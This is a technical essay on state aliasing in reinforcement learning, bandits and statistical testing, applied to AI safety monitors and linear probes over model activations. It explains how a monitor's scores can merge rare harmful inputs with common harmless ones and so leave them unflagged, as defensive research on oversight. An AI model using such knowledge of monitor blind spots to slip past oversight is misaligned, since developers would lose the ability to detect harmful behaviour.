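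A monitor that only ranks inputs, for example to decide which ones a human should review first, does not need correct probabilities. If three prompts have true probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 put them in the right order. Adjusting these scores to match observed frequencies could also correct the probabilities, because no two prompts share a score. Merging can still spoil a ranking if it causes errors large enough to change the order. For example, a B prompt with a score of 0.82 would come before a prompt that is correctly scored 0.5.

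Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between choosing actions and reporting values. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) studies how to estimate one policy's value from data collected under another. It derives separate conditions for dropping features in this task, rather than relying on the conditions for finding a good policy.

Approximate sufficiency has milder consequences for a monitor than for an agent that plans ahead. If the true probabilities of inputs with the same score differ by at most ε, a calibrated score is within ε of each of them. This bound is not divided by (1 − γ)², because the error does not build up over later steps. The expected loss from a wrong decision is at most ε times the sum of the losses from a miss and a false alarm. For ε = 0.01 and losses of 19 and 1, this limit is 0.2.

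For the same reason, a monitor that decides about each input separately often needs to meet only the weakest requirement in the table. If raising an alarm is the better choice for every input with a given score, it is also the better choice on average, provided that both options are compared on the same mixture of inputs, which a fixed set of labelled examples ensures. The problem in Hutter's example with α and β could recur if developers learn the true label only for inputs that the monitor flags, because the flagged and unflagged inputs are then different mixtures.

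A designer can also define sufficiency by results. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates a summary of an agent's history by how well a fixed language-model agent performs with it, without requiring the summary to preserve rewards or transitions. This is practical when nobody can write down the true probabilities. An equivalent test for a monitor would check whether its alarms are as good as those based on the full space. The test would cover only the inputs and penalties used in the evaluation, so a distinction that made no difference there could still matter after deployment.

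## Checking a projection against the full state: the MoBLeS algorithm

The pooled average hides the difference between A and B, but an agent that still records the dropped feature can keep a separate average for each state. The separate averages rest on less data, though. After 1,000 visits to the merged state, the agent has only 100 rewards from B. Hashemzadeh and colleagues designed MoBLeS (Model Based Learning with Subspaces) to use both kinds of estimate. The agent learns in the full space and in several projections at once. Before each action, it compares their estimates and relies on a projection only if the projection's estimate is close to the full-space estimate and more precise.

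### Learning in several spaces at once

The projections in MoBLeS are *feature subspaces*, which keep some of the state's features and drop the rest. In a five-by-five maze, for example, the full state is the agent's column and row, and the two subspaces are the column alone and the row alone. Suppose the goal lies to the right, and the agent has been in the first column nine times, five times in row 2 and four times in row 3. When it enters row 4 of that column for the first time, it has no data for that full state and would have to choose at random if it used only the full state. In the column subspace, it has data from the nine earlier visits, which may already favour moving right.

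The same generalization is harmful if a barrier in row 4 blocks movement to the right, because the column subspace merges the blocked square with the open ones.

MoBLeS is *model-based*, so the agent estimates how the environment works and computes Q-values from those estimates. For each state and action, it records the average reward and how often each next state followed. It keeps one model for the full space and one for each subspace, and updates all of them after every step. The subspace models therefore require more computation but no extra experience.

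### Optimistic and pessimistic Q-values

To compare two Q-values, the agent needs an interval for each. It starts with 90% intervals for the parts of its model. Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval for the average reward. For the probabilities of the next states, the agent uses Weissman's inequality, the bound for independent samples from the four-state example. With m possible next states and n visits, the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities add up to at most

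ε = √(2 ln((2^m − 2) / 0.1) / n)

with 90% probability. For two possible next states and 100 visits, ε is about 0.245.

The agent then computes the highest and lowest Q-values compatible with these intervals. For the highest, it sets the reward to the top of its interval and moves up to ε/2 of probability from the worst next states to the best one. The limit is ε/2 because any probability moved counts twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added. For the lowest, it does the opposite. It repeats both calculations over all the states until the values stop changing.

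Suppose an action leads equally often to two states worth 10 and 0 and gives no immediate reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The estimated Q-value is 4.5. After 100 visits the agent can shift a probability of 0.122 from one state to the other, so the Q-value lies between 3.4 and 5.6, even if the reward and the values of the next states are known exactly. In practice the next states' values have intervals too, so uncertainty about later steps widens the intervals for earlier ones.

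MoBLeS uses these bounds to choose between spaces, whereas earlier algorithms used the same kind of bounds to explore actions that might turn out well.

### The confidence degree

For each action, the agent gives every subspace a *confidence degree*. If the subspace's interval does not overlap the full-space interval, the degree is zero. Otherwise it is

degree = f(L_full / L_sub) × g(|Q_full − Q_sub| / overlap)

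L_full and L_sub are the lengths of the two intervals, Q_full and Q_sub are the two estimates, and the overlap is the length of the range the intervals share.

The factor f, which rewards precision, equals the ratio of the lengths if that ratio is above 1 and zero otherwise, so the agent uses a subspace only if its interval is the narrower one. The factor g increases with agreement. Hashemzadeh and colleagues define it as g(t) = −erfinv(2t − 1) for t up to 1/2 and as zero for larger t, where erfinv is the inverse error function. It is 0.91 at t = 0.1, 0.48 at t = 0.25 and 0.18 at t = 0.4, and it grows without limit as t approaches zero.

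The agent then takes the subspace with the highest degree for that action. If the degree is above 1, the agent uses the action's probability under a policy based on that subspace. Otherwise, it uses the action's probability under the full-space policy. After doing this for every action, it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The paper does not derive f, g or the threshold of 1. It says that f was determined by experiment and that the formulas could be improved.

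### Applying the rule to A and B

With a discount factor of zero, the Q-values for A and B are their mean rewards. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 visits and every average equals its expected value. The pooled interval is 0.82 ± 0.039. The interval for B, based on 100 visits, is 0.1 ± 0.122, far below the pooled interval. The degree in B is therefore zero, and the agent uses B's own estimate.

The interval for A, based on 900 visits, is 0.9 ± 0.041. Its lower end, 0.8592, is just above the pooled interval's upper end, 0.8587, so the two do not overlap. A slight overlap would not change the result, because the distance between the estimates would be many times the overlap and g would be zero. The agent therefore correctly uses the full-space estimate in both states.

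The rule is less reliable after a few visits. Suppose that rewards can now take any value between 0 and 1, with the same means as before. The agent has made nine visits to A, each with a reward of 0.9, and one visit to B, where it was lucky and received 0.8. The pooled average is 0.89, with an interval of 0.89 ± 0.387. The interval for B is 0.8 ± 1.224, which is wider than the whole range of possible rewards and contains the pooled interval. The calculation is then:

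- The ratio of the lengths is 1.224 / 0.387 = 3.16, so f is 3.16.
- The distance between the estimates is 0.09 and the overlap is 0.774. Their ratio is 0.116, so g is 0.84.
- The degree is 3.16 × 0.84, or about 2.7.

The degree is above 1, so the agent relies on the pooled estimate in B, although it is wrong by 0.79.

A typical first reward in B would have prevented this. If the reward had been 0.1, the distance would have been 0.72, or 0.93 of the overlap, and the degree would have been zero. The mistake is also easy to correct here, because the pooled estimate makes the action look good and the agent will probably try it again in B. A second reward of 0.1 would reduce the degree to less than 0.01. If the pooled estimate were too low instead, the agent would tend to avoid the action. With four actions and a random choice one time in ten, it would try an action the policy does not favour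 only about once in 40 visits.

The rule can also make the agent reject a harmless merge. Suppose every state in the merge gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the pooled estimate is right for all of them. The agent has visited the merged state 10,000 times, and 100 of those visits were to the current state. The pooled interval is 0.024 long, so the overlap cannot be longer than that. For the degree to exceed 1, the two estimates must be within about 0.011 of each other. But the average of 100 such rewards typically misses the true mean by about 0.05, so the agent relies on the pooled estimate only about one time in six, even though the two intervals overlap more than 99% of the time.

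The problem is that g divides the distance, which comes mostly from error in the less precise estimate, by the overlap, which the more precise interval limits. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not help, because the distance and the overlap then shrink at the same rate.

### Removing the state's own data

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Reward Maximization Justifies the Transition from Sensory Selection at Childhood*, Daee, Mirian and Ahmadabadi (2014) compared estimates differently. They studied single-step tasks, in which the agent acts once and receives a reward. They pointed out that a pooled estimate already contains the rewards from the current state, so comparing it directly with the state's own estimate partly compares the state's data with itself. Their *generalization test* subtracts the current state's rewards from the pool, then checks whether the interval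 for the remaining rewards overlaps the state's own interval.

When the agent is in A, subtracting A's rewards from the pool leaves only B's, so the test compares 0.9 with 0.1, whereas MoBLeS compares 0.9 with 0.82. If the averages equal their expected values and the intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, A's interval separates from that of the remaining data after about 42 visits to the merged state, but takes about 990 visits to separate from that of the full pool. When the agent is in B, subtraction makes only a small difference, about 42 visits instead of about 50, because B contributes only a tenth of the pooled data.

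The factor g partly compensates for this in MoBLeS, since the degree can drop below 1 long before the intervals separate. But g also reacts to chance differences, as the harmless merge example shows. The MoBLeS paper does not explain why it omits the subtraction. One possible reason is that subtraction is harder in tasks with several steps, where a Q-value also depends on the estimates for later states.

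Daee and colleagues wanted to explain why young children tend to rely on one sense at a time while adults combine their senses. In their simulation, an agent has to locate a stimulus at one of 30 positions. It receives a noisy visual reading and a noisier auditory one, then chooses a position, and its reward is larger the closer that position is to the stimulus. An agent that learns about each pair of readings separately has to estimate 27,000 values, compared with 900 for an agent that uses one sensor.

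The combined method uses a sensor's interval only if the sensor passes the generalization test. In one version, it selects the narrowest accepted interval for each action, caps its upper end at that of the full-space interval, and takes the action with the highest upper end. The table shows how many steps this version and a full-space learner needed to reach a given share of the total reward earned by an ideal observer that knows the noise levels. The last two columns are from a second experiment that added a sensor producing only random readings.

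| Share of ideal reward | Full space only | With single sensors | Full space only, plus noise sensor | With single sensors, plus noise sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38,113 | 5,010 | 1,141,640 | 5,557 |
| 75% | 81,179 | 10,341 | 2,437,811 | 17,289 |
| 90% | 348,945 | 43,281 | 10,036,225 | 974,986 |

The combined method was about eight times as fast in the first experiment. With the noise sensor, it was about 200 times as fast at the 60% mark and ten times as fast at the 90% mark. The noise sensor multiplies the size of the full space by 30, which slows the full-space learner from the start. The combined method can initially rely on vision or hearing alone, but it needs the full space for the last gains in accuracy. Daee and colleagues did not run a version without the generalization test, so the share of the speedup that came from the test is unknown.

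They also made the visual sensor fail after 100,000 steps. The test soon accepted vision less often. One version selected the accepted interval with the highest upper bound. It shifted towards hearing and used vision for only about 13% of its decisions. The version that selected the narrowest interval did not adapt, because by then it relied more on the full space, whose estimates dated mostly from before the failure. A full-space check can therefore become outdated when the environment changes.

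### Experiments in mazes

Hashemzadeh and colleagues tested MoBLeS in four simulated mazes: one with no obstacles, one with four rooms, one with nine rooms and aligned doors, and one with obstacles placed partly at random. The agent started each episode in a random square and had to reach a fixed goal. It lost up to 2 points for each step and 10 to 12 for hitting a wall, and it earned about 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten went in a random direction.

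The four baselines were the same model-based learner without subspaces, a standard form of Q-learning, a version of it with subspaces, and a learner that adds up estimates from the individual features. The last three used the best of several parameter settings. Each run lasted 100 episodes. The paper's text gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another, and the captions also give 15.

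MoBLeS earned more reward than the model-based learner without subspaces in all four mazes, and the difference was largest in the early episodes. That learner is the most informative baseline because it differs from MoBLeS only in lacking subspaces. The paper plots the results but doesn't give the size of the gain in numbers.

The researchers also plotted the average weight of each subspace over time. The weights fell slowly in the simpler mazes, where one coordinate is often enough to choose a good move, and very fast in the maze with partly random obstacles. They fell more slowly with nine rooms than with four. Hashemzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the aligned doors, which make a row or column a better guide to the right move. One would expect this pattern if the confidence degree responds to aliasing. However, the weights are averaged over all the steps of an episode, and the paper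 does not report how often the agent relied on a subspace that was wrong for the current state or rejected one that was right.

In the maze with partly random obstacles, the researchers tried setting the subspace weights for a state-action pair to zero after the agent's fifth visit to it. This crude cut-off worked better than the formula, which suggests that in a maze with severe aliasing, the confidence degree lets the agent rely on subspaces for too long, even though their weights already fall very fast there.

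Another experiment added four infrared sensors, which show whether there is a barrier directly above, below, left or right of the agent. The agent's position already determines these readings, but each sensor forms a subspace with only two possible readings, so the agent gathers data about each reading very quickly. With all six sensors, MoBLeS learned faster in the early episodes of all three mazes with obstacles, and the gain was greatest in the nine-room maze. A projection can therefore be useful even if it adds no information to the full space.

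### The convergence theorem

A theorem in the MoBLeS paper states that the Q-values in each subspace converge if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If a subspace's Q-value converges to a different value than the full-space Q-value does, its confidence degree converges to zero. Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that MoBLeS converges to the best policy.

The part of the theorem about the degree holds because both intervals shrink toward zero width as the number of visits grows. If the two estimates stay a fixed distance apart, their intervals eventually stop overlapping. The agent's random moves also satisfy the condition of unlimited visits, provided it can reach every square. But the theorem gives no number of visits after which the degree must be small, and the experiments lasted only 100 episodes.

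The rest of the argument has several problems. Merging states generally destroys the Markov property, as the dependent records in the four-state example showed. In a column with one blocked row, for instance, a failed move to the right makes another failure likely, because the agent is still in the same row. The paper calls it "obvious" that the task in each subspace has the Markov property, although a few lines earlier it describes the environment as only partially observable from within a subspace.

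This error weakens the guarantee for the pooled intervals because that guarantee assumes independent samples. It doesn't affect the full-space intervals, because the full state in these mazes has the Markov property.

The proof by contradiction that the subspace Q-values converge also contains a mistake. It assumes that the subspace's interval stays wide if the estimated transition probabilities do not converge. But the interval's width depends on the number of visits, so it shrinks whether or not the estimates converge. If the estimates keep changing, the agent gets a narrow interval around a moving value.

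Even if the subspace Q-values converge, the agent may not learn the best policy, because MoBLeS applies the confidence degree to each action separately. Suppose the agent can choose between the original action, which is worth 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and a second action that always gives 0.5, and that nine in ten visits are to A. In the full space, the second action is better in B, but in the subspace the pooled estimate for the original action stays above 0.8, so the original action looks better.

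Each policy chooses its preferred action with a probability of 0.95 and the other with a probability of 0.05. In B, the agent then combines them as follows:

- For the original action, the pooled and full-space estimates disagree, so the degree becomes zero. The agent uses the full-space probability, which is 0.05.
- For the second action, both estimates are exactly 0.5, and the pooled interval is narrower. The degree has no upper limit, so the agent uses the subspace probability, which is also 0.05.

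After rescaling, the agent chooses each action half the time. Its average reward in B is 0.3, compared with 0.48 if it had used the full-space policy for both actions. More data does not help, because the pooled estimate for the second action is correct. With noisy rewards, the two estimates would agree this closely only some of the time. The theorem does not rule out this outcome, because it places no constraint on the degree when the two Q-values converge to the same number.

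An agent could avoid the problem by choosing one space for the whole state and using that space's policy for every action.

### Comparing decisions instead of values

*Reinforcement Learning with Subspaces using Free Energy Paradigm* (Ghorbani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2020) presents a later method from the group that works in this way. It also allows a subspace to be any function that reduces the number of features, such as the distance to an opponent computed from two positions, so its subspaces are projections in the general sense.

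Their agent estimates, in each space, the probability that each action is the best one. It obtains these probabilities by treating the confidence intervals as bell-shaped distributions of the possible Q-values. For every space it then computes a score called the *free energy*, a term borrowed from physics:

F = −(1/α) ln Σₐ π(a) P_sub(a)^(α(1 − 1/β)) P_full(a)^(α/β)

P_sub(a) and P_full(a) are the probabilities that action a is best according to the subspace and the full space, and π(a) is the probability that the space's ordinary policy would choose a. To score the full space, the agent uses P_full in place of P_sub. It then selects the space with the lowest score. A subspace's score is low when P_sub is clearly highest for one action and P_full does not strongly contradict this. The constant β, set to 7 in the mazes, controls how much the full space counts, and α, set to 4, controls how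 far the agent may depart from the ordinary policy.

With these settings, suppose that the agent is in B and the subspace gives a 99% probability that the original action is better than the constant one. If the full-space data give each action a 50% probability of being better, the subspace scores 0.12 and the full space 0.69, so the agent uses the subspace. If the full-space data give a 90% probability that the constant action is better, the subspace scores 0.35 and the full space 0.12, so the agent uses the full space. The agent switches to the full space when this probability reaches about 79%.

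Ghorbani and colleagues compared their method with MoBLeS in eight mazes, including the original four, and in a simplified combat task from the video game StarCraft. Their method earned more reward on average. They designed one of the new mazes so that only the horizontal coordinate was useful for decisions. In that maze, their agent kept using that coordinate, while MoBLeS switched to the full space early in learning.

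Two features of MoBLeS could explain the early switch. The factor g can make it reject a harmless merge because of chance differences. MoBLeS also compares Q-values, so it can reject a subspace whose merged states share a best action but differ in value, as in Whitehead and Ballard's row of states. Comparing best actions instead would keep such a subspace in use. In the original maze with partly random obstacles, the five-visit cut-off pointed to the opposite problem, so a stricter or looser threshold alone would not fix both.

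Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that if the agent keeps exploring, it eventually selects the full space over any subspace that favours a different action. It may keep using a subspace that favours the same action, but this doesn't change the action it prefers.

If a monitor is used only to decide whether to raise an alarm, we only need to check whether the projection and the full space lead to the same decision. With an alarm threshold of 1/20, the pooled score of 0.82 would pass this check even for B, so we have to compare the values themselves when a monitor reports a probability.

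## Which kinds of aliasing a full-state check can detect, and at what cost in data

A full-state check can detect a harmful merge only if the agent records the feature that the projection drops and has enough data from the state whose value the projection gets wrong. Those data accumulate slowly when the state is rare, and an agent that already relies on the pooled estimate may collect hardly any.

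### How many observations the check needs

Suppose that a state's true value differs from the pooled value by D, and that the pooled interval is already so narrow that its width does not matter. The check exposes the merge when the state's own interval no longer contains the pooled value. If the state's average is close to its true value, this happens once the half-width of its interval falls to D. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of visits this takes is

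n = ln(2/δ) / (2D²)

where δ is the allowed error probability. At 90% confidence δ is 0.1, so a difference of 0.1 takes 150 visits. If the state makes up one input in 10,000, the agent needs about 1.5 million observations to collect them.

| Difference D | Visits to the state | Observations if it is 1 input in 100 | Observations if it is 1 input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 3 | 300 | 30,000 |
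| 0.1 | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 1.5 million | 150 million |

The top row uses the difference between B's value and the pooled value of 0.82. Errors that large show up quickly even in rare states, but halving the difference quadruples the data needed to detect it.

After 150 visits, the check succeeds about half the time, because the state's observed average is equally likely to fall above or below its true value. After 600 visits, the half-width is 0.05 and the check succeeds at least 95% of the time. If the state makes up one input in 10,000, collecting 600 visits takes about six million observations.

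Checking many states adds less to the data required. If an agent tests 10,000 states at 90% confidence each, the guarantee allows up to 1,000 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 10%, the agent can divide δ, the error probability allowed per state, by 10,000. This raises the requirement from 150 visits per state to about 610.

For a monitor, a visit is an input with a known label. A developer who already suspects a particular kind of input can label only inputs of that kind and needs 150 labels instead of 1.5 million, but still has to find or write those 150 inputs. This doesn't work for kinds of input that nobody has thought of.

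The formula also assumes that the agent tries the action on every visit to the state. If the agent tries it only about once in 40 visits, as in the earlier MoBLeS example, 150 trials require 6,000 visits, which take 60 million observations.

### An exception the agent rarely tries

More deliberate exploration does not remove this problem. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proved this for *bandit* problems, a simpler kind of reinforcement-learning task with a single state. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses one of N actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Its *regret* is the total expected reward it loses by not choosing the best arm in every round. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round tends to zero.

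An agent can keep a separate average for each arm and choose the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. This method, known as UCB, has a regret of order √(NT) for N arms and T rounds. A *linear* bandit algorithm assumes that each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. All arms share the same d weights, so each trial of one arm improves the estimates for the others, much as a feature subspace shares data between states. The algorithm's regret is of order d√T, however many arms there are. With 10,000 arms, ten features and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 100,000 for UCB and 10,000 for the linear algorithm.

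Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on every linear problem must have regret proportional to T on some problem in which a single arm departs from the linear model.

For example, suppose an algorithm with ten features has a regret of at most 10,000 over a million rounds on any linear problem. Give it one arm with a reward of 0.5 and 200,000 arms with a reward of zero. This problem is linear if, for instance, only one feature affects the reward and only the first arm has it. Each trial of a zero-reward arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so the algorithm can make at most 20,000 such trials on average, or 0.1 per arm. At least one of these arms therefore has at least a 90% chance of never being tried in the million rounds.

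If that arm's reward is 1 instead, it is the best arm. The algorithm observes no difference until it tries the arm, so it still has a 90% chance of never trying it. In that case it loses at least 0.5 in every round, or 500,000 in total. By the end, its confidence intervals for the weights are very narrow, and they imply that the arm's reward is 0.

The general proof uses a number of arms proportional to √T and lets the algorithm try the neglected arm a few times, though the rewards from those trials may by chance fail to reveal the change. This is a worst-case result because the problem depends on both T and the algorithm. It is compatible with Banerjee and Gopalan's robust region, where the agent keeps trying the best arm.

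Departures from the linear model that affect every arm can also make a linear algorithm keep choosing a worse arm. Ghosh and colleagues prove this for OFUL, a leading algorithm that chooses the arm with the highest reward compatible with its confidence region for the weights. Suppose two arms have average rewards of −0.8 and −0.4, which are modeled as θ and 2θ. Every fit to these rewards gives a negative θ, so the first arm looks better although it is worse. Once OFUL's confidence region contains only negative values of θ, it keeps choosing the first arm and receives 0.4 less reward per round, on average, than the second arm would give.

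Small departures from the linear model do less damage. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reviews results for problems in which every arm's expected reward lies within ε of that model. Known algorithms achieve regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, and a term of order εT is unavoidable. With ten features, a million rounds and ε = 0.01, the misspecification term is about 32,000, three times the other term. The misspecification term can be avoided under the paper's condition that an arm's departure from the model shrinks with the gap between its reward and the best one. The best arm has no gap, so it must fit the model exactly, which rules out a hidden best arm like the one in the example.

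A known limit on the departure from the linear model also helps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, study how to find all the arms that are nearly as good as the best. If no arm departs from the linear model by more than L, their algorithm can add L√d to its confidence radius, where d is the number of features, and keep its original guarantee. With L = 0.01 and ten features, this adds about 0.03. They argue that without a known limit, the linear model is no more useful than no model.

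### Testing the linear model first

Ghosh and colleagues also propose an algorithm, RLB, that tests for linearity before relying on it. It tries d + 1 arms k times each and fits the weights to the first d. It computes two intervals for the reward of the remaining arm, one from the fitted weights and one from that arm's own rewards. If the intervals overlap, it uses OFUL from then on; if they don't, it uses UCB. RLB makes this comparison only once, whereas MoBLeS repeats its own before every action.

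| Departure from linearity | OFUL | UCB | RLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | d√T | √(NT) | d√T |
| Large and widespread | T | √(NT) | √(NT) |

The guarantee in the bottom row requires departures from linearity to be widespread. If someone picks d + 1 arms at random and predicts the last from the others, the error must almost always exceed some fixed amount. A single odd arm does not meet this condition. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 arms and 20 features, RLB samples 21 arms, so it would include a single odd one only about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, it would find a perfect linear fit and switch permanently to OFUL.

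Detecting even widespread departures from the model requires enough samples. Ghosh and colleagues grouped documents from a Yahoo search-ranking data set into 500 clusters, treated each cluster as an arm with 50 features, and used the average user rating as its reward. A linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at most. With 70 trials per sampled arm, RLB detected the misfit and switched to UCB after 3,570 rounds. With ten trials, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, and RLB wrongly chose OFUL. Overlapping intervals can therefore mean either that the linear model is right or that there are too few data to show it is wrong.

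### Running both methods together

An agent can also keep using both methods. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (Cutkosky, Das and Purohit, 2020) treats whole algorithms as the arms of a higher-level bandit. In each round, the method picks either a linear algorithm or UCB, plays the arm that algorithm recommends, and passes the reward back to it. It chooses based on each algorithm's average reward so far, plus an allowance for how much the algorithm may still improve.

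The method permanently drops an algorithm if its rewards fall too far below its own earlier averages to be consistent with its claimed regret. This rule alone would not catch a linear algorithm that settles on a mediocre arm, because its rewards stay steady. The combined method moves away from such an algorithm only when UCB has a higher average reward. In one simulation, Cutkosky and colleagues gave the highest reward to the arm that the linear model ranks last. The linear algorithm almost never chose that arm, while UCB can find it by trying every arm.

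The protection has a cost. The method can achieve a regret of about P on linear problems and about Q on all others, for any P and Q that satisfy

P × Q = N × T

provided that neither is below the regret of the linear algorithm itself. With 10,000 arms and a million rounds the product is 10 billion. The designer can choose 100,000 for both, which gives up the advantage of the linear model, or 20,000 on linear problems and 500,000 on others. A regret of 10,000 on linear problems leaves a limit of one million on the others, which is no protection, since rewards between 0 and 1 cannot produce a larger regret. This trade-off matches a known lower bound, so a better algorithm could improve on it by logarithmic factors at most.

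Developers can avoid the exploration problem by labeling a random sample of all inputs, because the sample does not depend on the monitor's scores. Rare inputs are still rare in such a sample. If developers label only the inputs that the monitor flags, a harmful type with a low score goes unlabeled, just as the untried arm goes unsampled.

### Testing whether the full description adds information

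In the cases so far, the agent could return to the same state or arm and average its rewards. Activations are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so the check has to be stated more generally. Let Z be a probe's score, X an activation pattern that the score ignores, and Y the label. The sufficiency condition requires X and Y to be *conditionally independent* given Z, meaning that X adds no information about Y once Z is known.

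A test of this hypothesis raises a false alarm if it reports that X is relevant when it isn't. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a relevant X. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that when Z is continuous, a test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, also has at most 5% power to detect any real dependence, however much data it uses.

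The proof works by hiding one variable inside another. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example in which X and Y each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number Z, plus their own noise. X and Y are strongly related, and Z seems unrelated to either. But the exact value of Z reveals the digit, and once the digit is known, X adds no information about Y. A test that detects real conditional dependence in data that look like this would therefore raise a false alarm here. For every case of real dependence, Shah and Peters construct a similar-looking case in which X and Y are independent given Z.

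The result does not apply when Z takes only a few values, because the test can then examine each value separately. A merged state in a table is such a value, so the check works for A and B. Rounding a probe's scores into bands is less safe. Within a band from 0.8 to 0.9, inputs scored 0.89 may be harmful more often than inputs scored 0.81, so any activation that rises with the score will seem to add information.

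Shah and Peters restore power with an assumption about prediction. Their test fits one model that predicts X from the score and another that predicts Y from the score. For each input it multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f(zᵢ)) (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))

The test statistic is √n times the average of these products, divided by their standard deviation. It approximately follows a standard normal distribution if X is irrelevant and both models are accurate enough. They are accurate enough if the product of their mean squared distances from the true conditional averages is well below 1/n. With 10,000 labelled inputs, mean squared distances of 0.001 each would be small enough, but 0.01 each would be too large because their product equals 1/n.

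This test detects only an average relationship. If an ignored activation indicates harm at low scores and safety at high scores, the products can cancel, just as the errors for A and B did. Weighting different ranges of the score can recover the signal, but it can also increase false alarms. In a simulation by He and colleagues, false alarms rose sharply for some weightings when the prediction models had 200 training examples, but stayed under control with 1,000. The weightings with the greatest apparent power tended to be the ones that caused false alarms.

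He et al. consider such prediction errors a better explanation of failures in practice than hidden digits. They also show that more test data can make the test less reliable, so a check for aliasing can itself become confidently wrong. If the prediction models stay fixed while the test set grows, their small shared errors eventually exceed the shrinking threshold, and the test almost certainly reports a dependence that does not exist.

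Another way to restore power is to know how X is distributed for each score. Estimating this distribution requires no labels, so a developer could use large amounts of ordinary traffic. Sequential tests, which examine data as they arrive, have typically needed the exact distribution. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) presents a sequential test that tolerates estimation errors much better and raises far fewer false alarms, while keeping high power in simulations and in tests of fairness on real data.

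### Intervals for individual inputs

A confidence interval for each input's probability of harm faces a similar limit. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers intervals that contain the true probability for, say, at least 90% of inputs, without assumptions about how the data arise. If no input repeats exactly, such intervals must also contain the label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

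Suppose that every input has a 0.5 probability of being harmful. A data set with one label per input looks the same as one from a world in which half the inputs, scattered at random, are certainly harmful and the rest certainly harmless. In that world the true probabilities are 0 and 1, so a method that must work in both worlds has to allow for those values. Barber's formula gives an average interval length of at least 0.9, however large the data set. If every input has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, like A and B, the minimum is 0.5.

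*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that intervals can shrink when the number of possible inputs is finite. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) found that with M equally common inputs and n labelled examples, the shortest possible intervals have a length of order M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), so they can shrink only if M is well below n². With 10,000 examples, this length is about 0.1 for 10,000 possible inputs, but for 100 million the intervals give no useful limit. The threshold depends on n² because the method needs pairs of examples with the same input, and the number of such pairs grows with n²/M.

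Lee and Barber's method starts from any predictor, such as a probe, and uses the repeated inputs to estimate the predictor's average squared error. It then puts an interval of the same width around every prediction. The coverage holds on average over inputs, so the intervals can still miss every time for a rare type of input.

Knowing how smoothly the probability varies between similar inputs improves the limit, but knowing the distribution of the inputs does not. If the probability changes at no more than a known rate, the achievable interval length is of order n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of dimensions. A million examples give a length of 0.01 in one dimension, about 0.3 in ten, and 0.99 in 1,000. Smoothness alone is therefore almost no help for raw activations, and a useful bound needs a more restrictive assumption.

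A developer can instead ask for reliable coverage within groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. The paper proves that guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients requires ranges hardly narrower than giving everyone a 99.5% range. Narrower ranges are possible if the guarantee covers only a restricted class of groups, such as patients who are similar by a chosen measure.

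For a monitor, the groups might be languages, topics or styles of request. With 100 groups fixed in advance, estimating every group's rate of harm within 0.1 at 90% confidence overall takes about 380 labelled inputs per group by Hoeffding's inequality, or 38,000 in all. Comparing these rates with the monitor's average scores can expose a group that the monitor misjudges, but not errors that cancel out between two kinds of input in the same group.

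## What a linear probe merges, and how to measure it before use

A linear probe turns the activations h into the score σ(w · h + b). Because σ always increases, two inputs receive the same score exactly when they have the same weighted sum. Suppose the activations change by some v at right angles to w, which means that w · v = 0. Then

w · (h + v) + b = w · h + w · v + b = w · h + b

and the score stays the same, however large v is.

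### The geometry of a level set

With 4,096 activations, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to w. Each level set is therefore a 4,095-dimensional hyperplane, and the score shows only which hyperplane an input lies on.

For example, a probe on two activations with weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −3 gives the inputs (1, 3), (2, 1) and (−10, 25) the same sum, 2, and so the same score, 0.88. The third input is far from the other two, and perhaps from anything in the training data, but the score does not reflect this.

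*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that a linear probe's choice among K classes depends on at most K − 1 directions. A probe that picks one of 11 positions in a text thus uses at most ten directions, out of 1,024 or more. The same holds for a network's own final layer if it is linear. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) notes that such a layer responds only to the part of the representation that lies along its weights. The rest may contain further information about the task, but geometry alone cannot show whether it does.

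### Where the comparison with merged states breaks down

A level set is like a merged state in that the fraction of harmful inputs at a given score depends on how common each kind of input is, just as the pooled value for A and B depended on how often the agent visited each state.

However, activations hardly ever recur exactly, and even exact scores rarely repeat, so a developer has to group nearby scores before counting. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, which receives a reward after each action, a monitor in use normally gets no labels, so more traffic doesn't narrow any interval around its score. The developer has to measure the merging on labelled examples beforehand, or compute a bound at run time that needs no labels.

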